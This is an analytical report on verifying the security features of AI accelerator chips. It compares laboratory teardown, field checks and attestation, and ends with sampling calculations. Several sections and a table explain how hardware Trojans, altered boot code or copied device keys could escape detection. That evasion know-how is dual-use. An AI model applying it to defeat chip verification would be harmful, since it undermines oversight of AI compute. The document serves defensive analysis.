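# Laboratory teardown of AI chips to verify their security features

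## AI chips, their security features and who might alter them

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors called AI accelerators, or AI chips, which they install in data centres by the thousand. Many of these chips have security features, which are circuits, stored code and keys that restrict which software a chip will run or let it prove its identity to a distant computer. Researchers and governments have begun to treat these features as policy tools. For example, an exported chip could report roughly where it is, and a chip in a rival state's data centre could log its computations so that other states could check whether its owner was complying with an agreement. A state that relies on such reports needs to know that the chips really contain these features and that nobody has changed them.

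Laboratory teardown is one proposed way to find out whether a chip's security features have been altered. Inspectors draw a random sample of chips, open them, strip the silicon layer by layer, image each layer and compare the images with the agreed design. This destroys the chip, so the technique is called destructive physical analysis. In a field check, by contrast, an inspector examines chips where they run or are stored and leaves them working. This report calls the party that checks the chips the verifier and the party whose chips are checked the inspected party. The inspected party may have reason to conceal an alteration.

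### From the board to the transistor

An AI accelerator usually reaches a data centre as a circuit board, and a typical server holds eight of these boards. The board carries power converters, connectors and a small memory chip for firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the processor. The package in the middle of the board is a flat block that joins several pieces of silicon on a common base.

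The die, which carries the processor's circuits, is the most important of these pieces. High-bandwidth memory sits next to it in stacks of thin memory dies. In many designs, another piece of silicon beneath the processor and memory carries the wires between them. The H100, a widely used accelerator from the American designer Nvidia, has a processor die of 814 square millimetres with 80 billion transistors. Nvidia's later Blackwell generation puts two large dies in one package.

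Transistors are microscopic switches in a thin zone at the surface of the silicon. Above them, the factory builds a dozen or more layers of metal wiring separated by insulating material. The wires nearest the transistors are the finest, and those at the top are thick enough to distribute power across the die. Vertical metal connections called vias link one layer to the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of up to 100 layers for a modern chip, which presumably includes the many patterned layers that form the transistors.

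AI chips have billions of transistors, too many to draw one at a time, so designers assemble the digital parts from standard cells. These are small ready-made circuits that each do one job, such as acting as a logic gate or storing one bit. The cells are arranged in rows, and the same type of cell may appear millions of times on a die. Memory arrays and analog circuits follow other patterns.

### From a design to a chip

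Engineers first describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. Software translates this description into a netlist, a list of the circuit elements and the connections between them. Other programs then position every cell and route the wires and vias, producing a layout file that describes the geometry of every layer, usually in a format called GDSII. The translation uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores in parallel for a single design, according to an Amazon Web Services figure quoted by Baker and colleagues.

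The designer sends the layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Nvidia's main foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. Mask makers turn the file into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one step. The foundry uses light to transfer each pattern to a silicon wafer, then etches, implants or deposits material in that pattern. It repeats these steps until the wafer holds dozens of finished dies. Other plants may then test the dies, cut them apart, package them and mount the packages on boards.

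Every die made with the same masks has the same pattern, apart from accidental defects. Anything that has to differ between chips, such as a serial number or a secret key, is added separately after the pattern is in place. A verifier must therefore consider both the pattern, which thousands of chips share, and the history of each chip.

### What the security features do

Most of the features come into use when the chip starts up. On receiving power, the chip runs its boot code, a short program in read-only memory. The factory fixes this program in the silicon, so neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can rewrite it electronically. Baker and colleagues mention flaws in Apple's boot code that no electronic update could repair. The boot code is part of the root of trust, which holds the chip's keys and checks the first software it runs. In secure boot, each program then verifies the digital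 signature on the next before handing over control, so the chip runs only system software that an authorised party, normally the vendor, has approved.

Fuses are tiny one-time switches that the manufacturer sets to record a serial number, disable test connections or fix which signatures the chip will accept. The device key is a secret number, different in every chip, that the chip uses to sign messages. In attestation, the chip uses this key to sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and a remote verifier checks the signature. The verifier can trust the statement only as far as it can trust the key and the chip's circuits.

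Baker and colleagues consider secure boot indispensable for a verifier who wants to rely on features inside the chip. It must at least be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can secretly disable it, and it should come with a private key that the chip's owner cannot read or overwrite unnoticed. They consider confidential computing, which shields data and programs from the machine's operator while the chip works on them, useful but not essential. Designers including Nvidia, Google and China's Huawei have built or announced versions of it.

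These features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the protections of leading companies. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the confidential computing and root-of-trust technology of Intel and its competitor AMD. Several interviewees recommended reserving a region of the chip exclusively for security. Leading AI chips lack such a region, and in Nvidia's processors a component that also has other functions handles security.

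A vulnerability of this sort is a flaw in the design rather than an alteration, so a chip that matches its design perfectly may still have it. Laboratory comparison checks only whether the chip is the one the parties agreed on.

### Where an alteration can enter

Many people handle a chip or its design between the first line of design code and an inspection, and someone can alter the chip at four points in that process.

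| Stage | Who could make the change | Example | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer, its staff, or a supplier of circuit blocks or design software | A hidden command that switches a security feature off | Every chip of that design |
| Fabrication | The foundry, the mask maker, or anyone able to substitute the layout file | Extra gates in unused space on the die | Every chip from the altered masks |
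| Packaging and board assembly | Packaging and test contractors, board and server makers | A substitute die, a copy of the device key, an extra component on the board | Single chips or batches |
| After sale | The owner, the data-centre operator, a reseller, anyone with access in transit | A cut wire on the die, a stolen key, a disabled setting | Single chips |

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, concealed change to a chip's circuits. One type, a fabrication-stage alteration, changes the layout files or masks, so every chip made from them shares it. The attacker does the work only once but cannot control where the altered chips go, and discovering the change in one chip makes all the others suspect. Another type, a single-chip alteration, changes an individual chip after fabrication. The attacker must repeat the work for each chip, but the rest of the production run is unaffected.

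Examining one chip is enough, in principle, to reveal a fabrication-stage alteration, provided that the laboratory's method can recognise it. An alteration to a single chip escapes even a perfect method if that chip is not in the sample, so how many chips to sample is a separate question. In an intermediate case, a foundry under a government's orders could make a second set of masks and use it for only some wafers. The second set would cost millions of dollars, a modest sum for a state, and a verifier who sampled chips only from the unaltered wafers would find nothing.

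Alterations at the design stage are harder to detect because the agreed design may itself contain them. The laboratory images would then match the layout file exactly, including the backdoor. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verifier that distrusts the designer must check both that the chip matches the claimed design and that the claimed design is free of backdoors. A dishonest designer could also show the verifier a clean layout file and send a different one to the foundry. This counts as a fabrication-stage alteration, and comparing the images with the clean file could expose it.

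In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring AI training through its chips, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world able to make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the class used for efficient AI training. The plants that cut and package dies are less concentrated, so Shavit wanted secure transport and an unbroken record of custody from the wafer to the final owner.

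After a chip is sold, its owner can handle it unsupervised. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can undermine attestation and signature checks, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would find. That seems reasonable for drilling, cutting or rewiring, but less so for changes that need no tools, such as turning off secure boot. Baker and colleagues count this as tampering, and much hardware has an option for it.

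### Proposals for laboratory checks

Proposals to inspect a sample of AI chips predate any detailed plan for taking them apart by several years. In Shavit's 2023 scheme, the verifier picks chips at random from those an operator owns and examines them on the spot or at a neutral site. The inspector matches the serial number, reads the chip's activity logs and looks for physical tampering with the logging mechanism. These steps address what an owner may have done. Shavit considered sabotage earlier in the supply chain too large a problem for his paper, but he recommended roots of trust with openly published designs, so that distrustful parties could study them for backdoors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to adopt one such design, Caliptra.

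Baker and colleagues point out that even if a circuit's design is published, a verifier would still have to confirm that the circuit controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. Only examining the manufactured chip, or closely supervising its manufacture, can show that.

Two other works discussed inspecting chips earlier. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) raised the possibility of inspecting them shortly after production, and noted that random sampling finds non-compliant items quickly when they make up a large share of the total. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggested that inspectors at chip factories could check whether the chips made there comply with any agreement about hardware.

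Scher and Thiergart (2024) came closer to proposing laboratory examination in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. To check that nobody had planted a backdoor in a chip design to evade an agreement, they suggested that international inspectors could evaluate the design and then confirm that "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips are implementing the intended design". A few experts from each country could do the work under strict information security. Their entry on the subject does not name a method for examining the chips.

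The fullest proposal comes from Baker and colleagues, in a July 2025 working paper from the American research institute RAND that had not been formally peer reviewed. In a table of ways to secure each layer of a computing system, they propose "delayering", "scanning" and "circuit verification" of "a random sample" for the hardware, with oversight of manufacturing as an addition or alternative. Delayering means removing a chip's layers one at a time. The verifier then checks that the manufactured layout precisely matches the claimed layout, and that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed netlist, with no analog circuits added. The paper also sketches ways to speed up the scanning.

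Baker and colleagues consider an unusually hostile situation, in which the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all be working together against the verifier under a government's direction. They think strong hardware checks are most necessary when the verifier distrusts the chips' suppliers and the inspected party operates the chips. A verifier that buys and runs its own equipment has simpler options, such as choosing another supplier.

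They describe all three laboratory steps as technically ambitious and list matching a scanned layout to the original design code as an open research problem. They are optimistic because the semiconductor industry already takes chips apart to analyse failures and to support intellectual property lawsuits. That experience only partly applies to verification. A failure analyst often knows roughly which circuit is faulty, and an expert in a patent case knows which function to look for, but a verifier searching for a concealed change may not know where to look or what to look for.

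### Suspicion on both sides

Exporters fear that buyers will disable or falsify the features that report on a chip. Smuggling gives some support to that fear. In 2025 American investigators broke up a ring in Texas that had allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on shipments with the name of a fake company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House proposed exploring location verification on advanced chips, and the proposed Chip Security Act called for it on export-controlled accelerators.

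Buyers have the opposite worry, that a chip contains undisclosed features. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a reduced-performance accelerator it had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The notice, given in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), required Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and to submit supporting materials. A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It identified no circuit or test result.

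Nvidia immediately denied the charge, stating that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia responds to security summoning*). The following week David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in means of disabling chips would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He considered optional software under the user's control to be different and acceptable. His arguments explain why Nvidia should not want a backdoor, but they gave a Chinese buyer nothing it could check for itself.

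Despite the denial, by 12 August the Chinese authorities had sent a range of firms notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking chips through software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional service, developed by Nvidia for its customers, that uses the chips' confidential computing functions and estimates their location from communication delays. The Korea Times reported that by December 2026 the company had said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool. This requirement is in tension with Reber's emphasis on the user's consent, and it gives both sides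 more reason to care what the chips contain.

The two fears call for different laboratory work. A Chinese company that owns H20s can take them apart without asking anyone, but it needs Nvidia's layout file to compare the images with. If Nvidia had designed in a backdoor, it would be in that file too, so the images would still match. An American verifier worried about tampering in a Chinese data centre could get the design from Nvidia, but would have difficulty getting hold of the chips and picking ones that somebody has altered.

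## What inspectors can check without destroying a chip

A field check leaves the chip working, so a verifier can apply it to every chip in a data centre instead of a sample. The inspector also examines the same chip that will stay in use. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, points out that a laboratory examines either a chip that merely represents the one in use, or the chip itself, which strangers then handle on its way back. However, field checks show much less of the circuits, and several of them rely on outputs from the suspect chip itself.

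### Markings, seals and appearance

The simplest check is to compare the serial number printed on the package or board with the seller's records. The inspector can also read the number stored in the chip's fuses. Matching numbers show that the inventory is consistent and rule out a careless swap, but they don't show what is inside the package. While tracing the cause of a faulty batch, Huang dissolved the casings of microSD memory cards that were all sold as the same two-gigabyte Kingston product. He found many different chips inside and suspected that some came from unrecorded production runs. Printed labels are easy to replace, and the alleged smugglers in Texas did so. A number held in fuses is harder to change, though an altered chip could return any number its maker chose.

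Seals and tamper-evident coatings show whether anyone has opened an enclosure since the inspector closed it. Some coatings contain randomly scattered reflective particles, which the inspector photographs at installation and again at each visit, because an intruder could not easily reproduce the arrangement. An intact seal does not show whether anyone tampered with the chip before sealing, when the foundry, the packaging plant and the server maker all handled it. Seals also do not prevent changes made over a network, such as installing new firmware or disabling a setting. Data centres regularly replace failed parts, so inspectors would have to supervise repairs or accept broken seals. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that still need research.

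In a visual inspection, the inspector compares the board with photographs of a reference board and looks for added components, fresh solder, scratches or drill marks. This can rule out obvious physical work on the board and the outside of the package, but it doesn't reveal the chip's circuits. The processor usually sits face down under a heat sink, and removing the heat sink exposes only the back of the silicon, which looks like a plain silvery square. Security-checkpoint X-rays pass almost straight through silicon, so they show the outline of a die but little of its circuitry. Laboratory X-ray and acoustic instruments show more.

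### Functional tests

In a functional test, the inspector gives the chip known inputs and compares its outputs, speed and error reports with the expected ones. The inspector can test security features the same way, for example by trying to load software with an invalid signature or to open a test connection that the manufacturer should have disabled. A chip with secure boot simply switched off would fail. The test is cheap and needs no access to the silicon.

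Passing a test shows only that the chip behaved correctly on the inputs the inspector tried. An attacker can add a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a single trigger, such as one particular 64-bit number. The chip would then reject every program with an invalid signature in the test and still accept the one the attacker had prepared. There are about 18 billion billion 64-bit numbers, so an inspector trying a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

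Many chips also have built-in self-tests, in which dedicated circuits test the rest of the chip and report the result. Huang warns that a hardware Trojan with enough extra circuitry could detect the test and output the correct results.

The verifier can learn somewhat more by comparing chips with each other. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new devices with known ones as a rough check on a designer's performance claims. If the designer understated a chip's speed, its owner could do more computing than the verifier counts. For equipment that the verifier operates, they propose running the same computation on devices from different suppliers. If a backdoor changed the result on one device, the results would differ, unless the suppliers had coordinated their backdoors.

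### Why attestation is circular

Inspectors can use attestation to check which firmware a chip is running. When the chip starts, its boot code computes a hash of the firmware it is about to run. The hash is a short number that changes if the firmware changes. A signed statement from the chip contains this hash, and the verifier compares it with the hash of the approved firmware. A match is good evidence that the chip is running the approved firmware, as long as the boot code is genuine.

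Altered boot code, however, can load malicious firmware and sign the hash of the approved firmware instead. The attacker can store that hash in advance because it is only a few dozen bytes long. The chip's real key produces the signature, so it is valid, and the verifier receives exactly the statement an unaltered chip would have sent. Cryptography can protect the statement from changes on its way to the verifier, but it cannot ensure that the statement was true when the chip signed it. Adding a circuit that measures the boot code before it runs does not solve the problem, because that circuit is part of the same chip and could have been altered too.

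In secure boot, firmware attests to itself, a problem Baker and colleagues compare with compilers that hide their own Trojans. In the classic example, which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) inserts a backdoor into other programs and into new versions of itself, so reading the source code does not reveal the backdoor. Baker and colleagues conclude that the verifier may need to delayer and scan the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part with the first boot code. Attestation should still catch less sophisticated firmware Trojans, and they consider it relatively straightforward if the layers beneath it are secure.

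A laboratory could therefore examine a few chips to establish that the boot code and the circuits around it match the agreed design, and inspectors could then use attestation to check the firmware of every chip made from the same masks. This would still fail for a chip that somebody had altered individually, or whose device key somebody had copied. Anyone with a copy of the key can use an ordinary computer to sign any statement as if it came from the chip.

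The approved value used in attestation normally comes from the designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who distrusts the designer work with the inspected party to simulate a correct start-up and record the values it produces. The designer can usually sign firmware updates too, so the verifier would need a way to revoke the designer's key.

The second problem is that a statement signed on Monday does not show what the chip ran on Tuesday. Baker and colleagues list several remedies, including a firmware update that makes secure boot impossible to disable, a counter that advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware, and requests for attestation at random times. Vendors have tried the first remedy, but left flaws that attackers could exploit. Random requests may be impossible where the data centre is cut off from outside networks for security. The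 counter is a circuit on the chip, so a verifier who doubts the hardware must also confirm that the counter is genuine.

### Power and electromagnetic fingerprints

Every operation in a chip draws current and produces a weak electromagnetic field. An inspector can run a fixed program, record either signal and compare the recording with one from a reference chip. The chip has to run the program, but its software doesn't have to report the measurement, which the inspector takes from outside. A close match shows that the two chips behave alike on that program. A mismatch can expose a wrong processor model, a substantially different circuit or an extra device drawing power from the board.

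Small Trojans are much harder to find this way. A Trojan of 1,000 simple gates would have about 4,000 transistors, or one for every 20 million on an H100. If it drew power in proportion, it would account for about 35 microwatts of the accelerator's 700 watts, and an inactive Trojan would draw less. Small manufacturing variations make the power draw of genuine chips differ by far more than that. A probe held close to one part of the die can make detection more likely, but the inspector has to choose the right part and remove the heat sink without disturbing the measurement. The method also needs a reference chip known to be clean. If every chip from the same masks has the Trojan, the reference chip has it too and the recordings will match.

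Baker and colleagues would use power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre does, and they mention electromagnetic measurement as a way to confirm a chip's clock speed.

### Infrared imaging through the back of the silicon

Infrared imaging is the only one of these field checks that shows the circuits themselves. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, where ordinary digital camera sensors respond weakly. In Huang's method, Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) inspection, the inspector shines infrared light through the exposed back of a mounted chip. The light passes the transistors, reflects off the lowest metal layers and returns through the silicon to the camera.

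Huang estimates that the signal is about a hundred times weaker than in ordinary photography, because a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity at 1,000 nanometres and 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. A brighter lamp and exposures of several seconds make up the difference. He used light-emitting diodes at 1,070 nanometres and cameras without their infrared filters, whereas earlier researchers used a scanning laser instrument that costs roughly a million dollars.

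Huang photographed a 3.9-millimetre-wide touchscreen controller from older iPhones at about 1.67 micrometres per pixel. The image shows memory arrays, circuits that convert analog signals to digital, and a large area of standard cells whose texture varies with the density of the wiring. On a larger processor, made in a 55-nanometre process, he reached about 1.13 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for this wavelength, and could see rows of amplifiers in the memory and some large transistors at the chip's external connections. An inspector can therefore count a chip's major blocks and, according to Huang, determine the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns, even in processes below 10 nanometres.

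Single logic gates are too small to see, and an AI chip is far denser than anything in these demonstrations. The H100 has on average about 98 transistors per square micrometre, so one pixel at Huang's best resolution would cover about 125 transistors, enough for about 30 simple gates. An extra memory or processor core would be easy to see, but a few altered gates would change a pixel's brightness only slightly, if at all.

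Huang proposes combining the infrared image with self-tests. A Trojan that fakes a self-test needs circuitry of its own. If the test mixes data from the chip's normal operation into its result, the Trojan must also track those data, and each extra bit requires a storage cell and a handful of gates. A designer can therefore make the test demanding enough that any circuit able to fake it would be visible in infrared. Huang estimates that a few bits would be enough in a 28-nanometre process, because the extra circuitry would take up several square micrometres. Finer processes would need more bits.

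The argument is sound, but it depends on a self-test that the designer has built for the purpose. An attacker could also spread the extra gates among ordinary logic, and Huang suggests measuring signal delays to make that harder. In 2013 Becker and colleagues proposed a Trojan that alters only the doping of transistors, the impurities that determine how the silicon conducts, without adding or moving any circuit. Huang concedes that IRIS and most other forms of inspection would probably not detect it, though he thinks suitable self-tests could force an attacker to make larger changes.

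To image an AI accelerator, the inspector has to take off the heat sink, and the lid if there is one, and still cannot see the silicon beneath the processor or the lower dies in each memory stack. Chipmakers have also begun to introduce processes that route power through the back of the wafer, which puts metal in the path of the light. The inspector also needs something to compare the image with. Huang considers the method most effective for openly published designs, because with a closed design the inspector does not know what to look for. Leading AI chips have closed designs. An agreed design or a reference image would solve that problem, and IRIS could then rule out large substitutions and additions, but not small ones.

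### Detecting tampering in the factory

The finest circuits are easiest to measure before the factory covers them with more layers. Factories already measure wafers between production steps, recording in-line data such as line widths and layer alignment. At a January 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a way to use these data to detect malicious tampering during fabrication without destroying the chips. The workshop summary, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), also includes an argument by Jeff Andersen of Google and Eric Eilertson of Microsoft that cloud providers, as chip buyers, must verify that their hardware is authentic and cannot do so alone.

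In-line detection could catch some changes that infrared imaging misses, since factory instruments measure features far smaller than a micrometre. However, the foundry owns the instruments and the data, so a foundry that had substituted a mask could supply measurements from unaltered wafers. A verifier that distrusts the foundry would need inspectors in the factory, or measurements that the foundry could not falsify. Neither would detect changes made after the wafer leaves the factory.

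### What current policy relies on

American policy focuses on where chips are. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025, and the House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved a version in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expected that version to cost about $12 million to administer through 2031. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the requirements that month as untested and potentially unworkable. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, recalled that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply.

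By November the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation act included the measure, and the measure's supporters were pressing to keep it in the final text (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it with minimal changes, according to people familiar with the talks (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

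A detailed text from June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism must show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. The text lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic declarations by an American company, or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips (the text calls these "attestations", but they are statements by a company, not by a chip);
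- location checks that measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

None of these options is laboratory analysis. The last might be broad enough to include it, but a teardown shows what a chip contains, while the requirement concerns where the chip has gone. Under Huizenga's text, the rules may require companies to report evidence of tampering, and later assessments must examine how to prevent it and what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale. The text does not direct the Secretary to require any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, so the first rules would probably rely on features that chips already have.

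Signal-based location checks also depend on attestation. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the responding device at most about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. The method relies on modern AI chips being able to attest cryptographically to their identity, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. However, the delay limits only the distance to whatever device holds the key, so if a smuggler could copy the key into a computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer for a chip in China.

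*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several forms of geolocation are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise described the findings in an October interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only physical inspections and signal-based checks met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-based checks. Feldgoise acknowledged that the signal-based method has serious limitations and recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

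These findings concern smuggling, and a check that some chips evade can still help against it by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs. Feldgoise did not name laboratory teardown as a method. Nvidia's measures of November 2026 also focus on smuggling. The company will require its tracking tool at some overseas data centres and check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A verifier relying on any of these location checks has to assume that the chip's identity and security circuits are genuine.

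### Alterations that field checks miss

In the table, "likely" means a competent inspector would probably notice the alteration, "possible" means detection depends on the circumstances, and "gap" means the check has little or no chance of detecting it. The ratings are judgements based on how each method works, not measured sensitivities. They assume the inspector has the agreed design or a clean reference chip.

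| Alteration | Markings and seals | Visual inspection | Functional tests | Attestation | Power or electromagnetic fingerprint | Infrared imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different die in the package | gap | possible | possible | likely, unless the key was copied | likely | likely |
| Extra component on the board | possible, if added after sealing | likely | gap | gap | possible | gap |
| Secure boot switched off | gap | gap | likely | likely | gap | gap |
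| Altered updatable firmware | gap | gap | possible | likely, if the boot code is genuine | possible | gap |
| Altered boot code in read-only memory | gap | gap | possible | gap | possible | gap |
| Copied device key | possible, if copying required opening a seal | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| Wire cut or rerouted on one die | possible, if done after sealing | possible | possible | gap | gap | possible |
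| Large circuit block added at fabrication | gap | gap | gap | gap | possible | likely |
| A few gates added or changed at fabrication | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| Changed transistor doping | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| Backdoor in the agreed design | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |

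## How many chips to sample

To find alterations that field checks miss, a verifier has to send chips to a laboratory. The laboratory destroys most of the chips it examines, so the verifier wants the smallest sample that still gives a good chance of finding an altered one. The sample size depends on the share of chips that are altered and on how reliably the laboratory detects alterations, but barely on the size of the fleet.

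### Deriving the sample size

Suppose the inspected party has N chips and M of them are altered. A chip picked at random is then unaltered with probability 1 − M/N. If the verifier makes n independent draws, the probability that all of them yield unaltered chips is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. The verifier wants at least one altered chip in the sample with probability p, so this number must be no greater than 1 − p. Solving for n gives

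n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the verifier rounds the result up.

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip in a fleet of 100,000, the verifier needs to sample 22 chips if 10% of the fleet is altered, or 230 if 1% is altered. The verifier would also need 230 for a fleet of a million chips with 1% altered.

So far the laboratory recognises every altered chip it receives. In practice it recognises one with some probability s, the sensitivity of its method. Each draw then exposes an alteration with probability sM/N, and the formula becomes

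n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − sM/N)

If 1% of the chips are altered and the sensitivity is 0.5, the verifier needs to sample 460 chips for a 90% chance of detecting at least one altered chip. When sM/N is small, 2.3 divided by sM/N gives nearly the same answer for a 90% target.

The figure of 230 chips assumes independent draws, which could pick the same chip twice. This can't happen in practice because the laboratory destroys each chip it samples, but correcting for it reduces the sample only to 229. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses a different approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that this approximation exceeds the exact sample size by at most three items in the cases that matter to the agency.

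To have a 90% chance of finding a single altered chip among 100,000, the verifier would have to destroy 90,000 of them. Random sampling is therefore impractical against an attacker who needs only one altered chip, for example to leak a valuable model, but it can catch cheating that requires many, such as a large, undeclared training run.

The verifier must decide how many altered chips would be a serious problem. For nuclear material, the IAEA bases the equivalent threshold on the amount needed for a weapon, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. There is no agreed threshold for AI chips.

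A clean sample doesn't prove that the whole fleet is clean. The plant-health organisation NAPPO gives the same warning about pests, because sampling can show only that infestation is below a chosen level, with a known confidence. If the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines, a fleet with 1% or more of its chips altered has at most a one in ten chance of producing a clean sample of 230.

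### What the sample costs

In spring 2026 a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators cost about $550,000 in the United States, according to industry sources cited in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. That is $68,750 per accelerator, which is somewhat more than the cost of destroying one, because the price includes the rest of the server, which the laboratory doesn't need to destroy.

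| Share of chips altered | Sensitivity | Chips needed for 90% detection | Cost of replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 22 | $1.5 million |
| 1% | 1 | 230 | $15.8 million |
| 1% | 0.5 | 460 | $31.6 million |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,302 | $158 million |

A fleet of 100,000 such accelerators would cost about $6.9 billion, so losing 230 of them would be a small proportional loss. The loss would be heavier for an owner in China, where American rules bar their sale. The same server cost about $1 million there in the spring, and by November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. At that price, replacing 230 accelerators would cost about $98 million, assuming the owner could find that many for sale.

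The verifier can spread the loss of chips over several years. If 1% of the chips are altered and teardown always detects an alteration, tearing down 100 chips a year gives a 63% chance of detection by the end of the first year, 87% by the end of the second and 95% by the end of the third. This works only if the altered chips stay in the fleet and the verifier draws a new random sample each year.

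### Alterations shared by a whole mask set

For a fabrication-stage alteration among chips from the same masks, M equals N, and the formula reduces to n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − s). A method with a sensitivity of 0.9 needs one chip for a 90% chance of detection, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 needs four. The small number of chips that Scher and Thiergart would check is therefore reasonable for this kind of alteration.

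However, the calculation for four chips assumes that each examination is an independent chance to notice the change. This is reasonable if the laboratory misses alterations by accident, for example because polishing damaged the relevant spot on one chip, but not if its method cannot detect the change at all. A laboratory that images only metal wiring will miss a change in transistor doping no matter how many chips it examines.

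Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 30% chance that the foundry's change is one the method cannot detect, and that the method finds any other change in 90% of the chips that have it. Examining one chip then gives a 63% chance of detection, examining two gives 69%, and no number of chips gives more than 70%. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, treats random and systematic measurement errors in nuclear inspections separately for a similar reason. When the errors are systematic, a larger sample can reach the target detection probability only if the instrument's own chance of detection is higher than the target. A verifier with a few chips from one mask set therefore gains more by examining them with different methods than by repeating one method on all of them.

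The small sample also depends on knowing which chips came from which masks. If a foundry secretly used a second set of masks for 5% of the chips, the verifier would have to thoroughly examine 45 randomly chosen chips for a 90% chance of including at least one made with the second set. Production records could reduce that number, but a dishonest foundry could falsify them.

Saving time can also use up more chips. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies of a chip, each down to a different layer, and imaging all the layers at once. For a chip with 100 layers, one complete set of images would take 100 chips, worth about $6.9 million at the American price, and reducing noise in the images would take more. They also suggest imaging only certain components, such as a known security module, which saves time without destroying extra chips.

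Combining layers from different chips works only for alterations that all the chips share. If somebody has cut a wire in one layer of one chip, the laboratory will see the cut only if it images that layer of that chip. With 100 layers, the sensitivity for such a change falls to about 0.01. If 1% of chips were altered this way, the verifier would need to sample about 23,000 chips.

### Alterations to single chips

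An attacker who alters chips after fabrication can choose how many to alter and where to put them. If 1% of the chips are altered, the verifier must randomly sample 230 to have a 90% chance of finding an altered one, even if the laboratory never misses an alteration. Completely stripping and imaging hundreds of large processors is far beyond what a laboratory could do in a reasonable time, so only a quick examination is practical for a sample this large.

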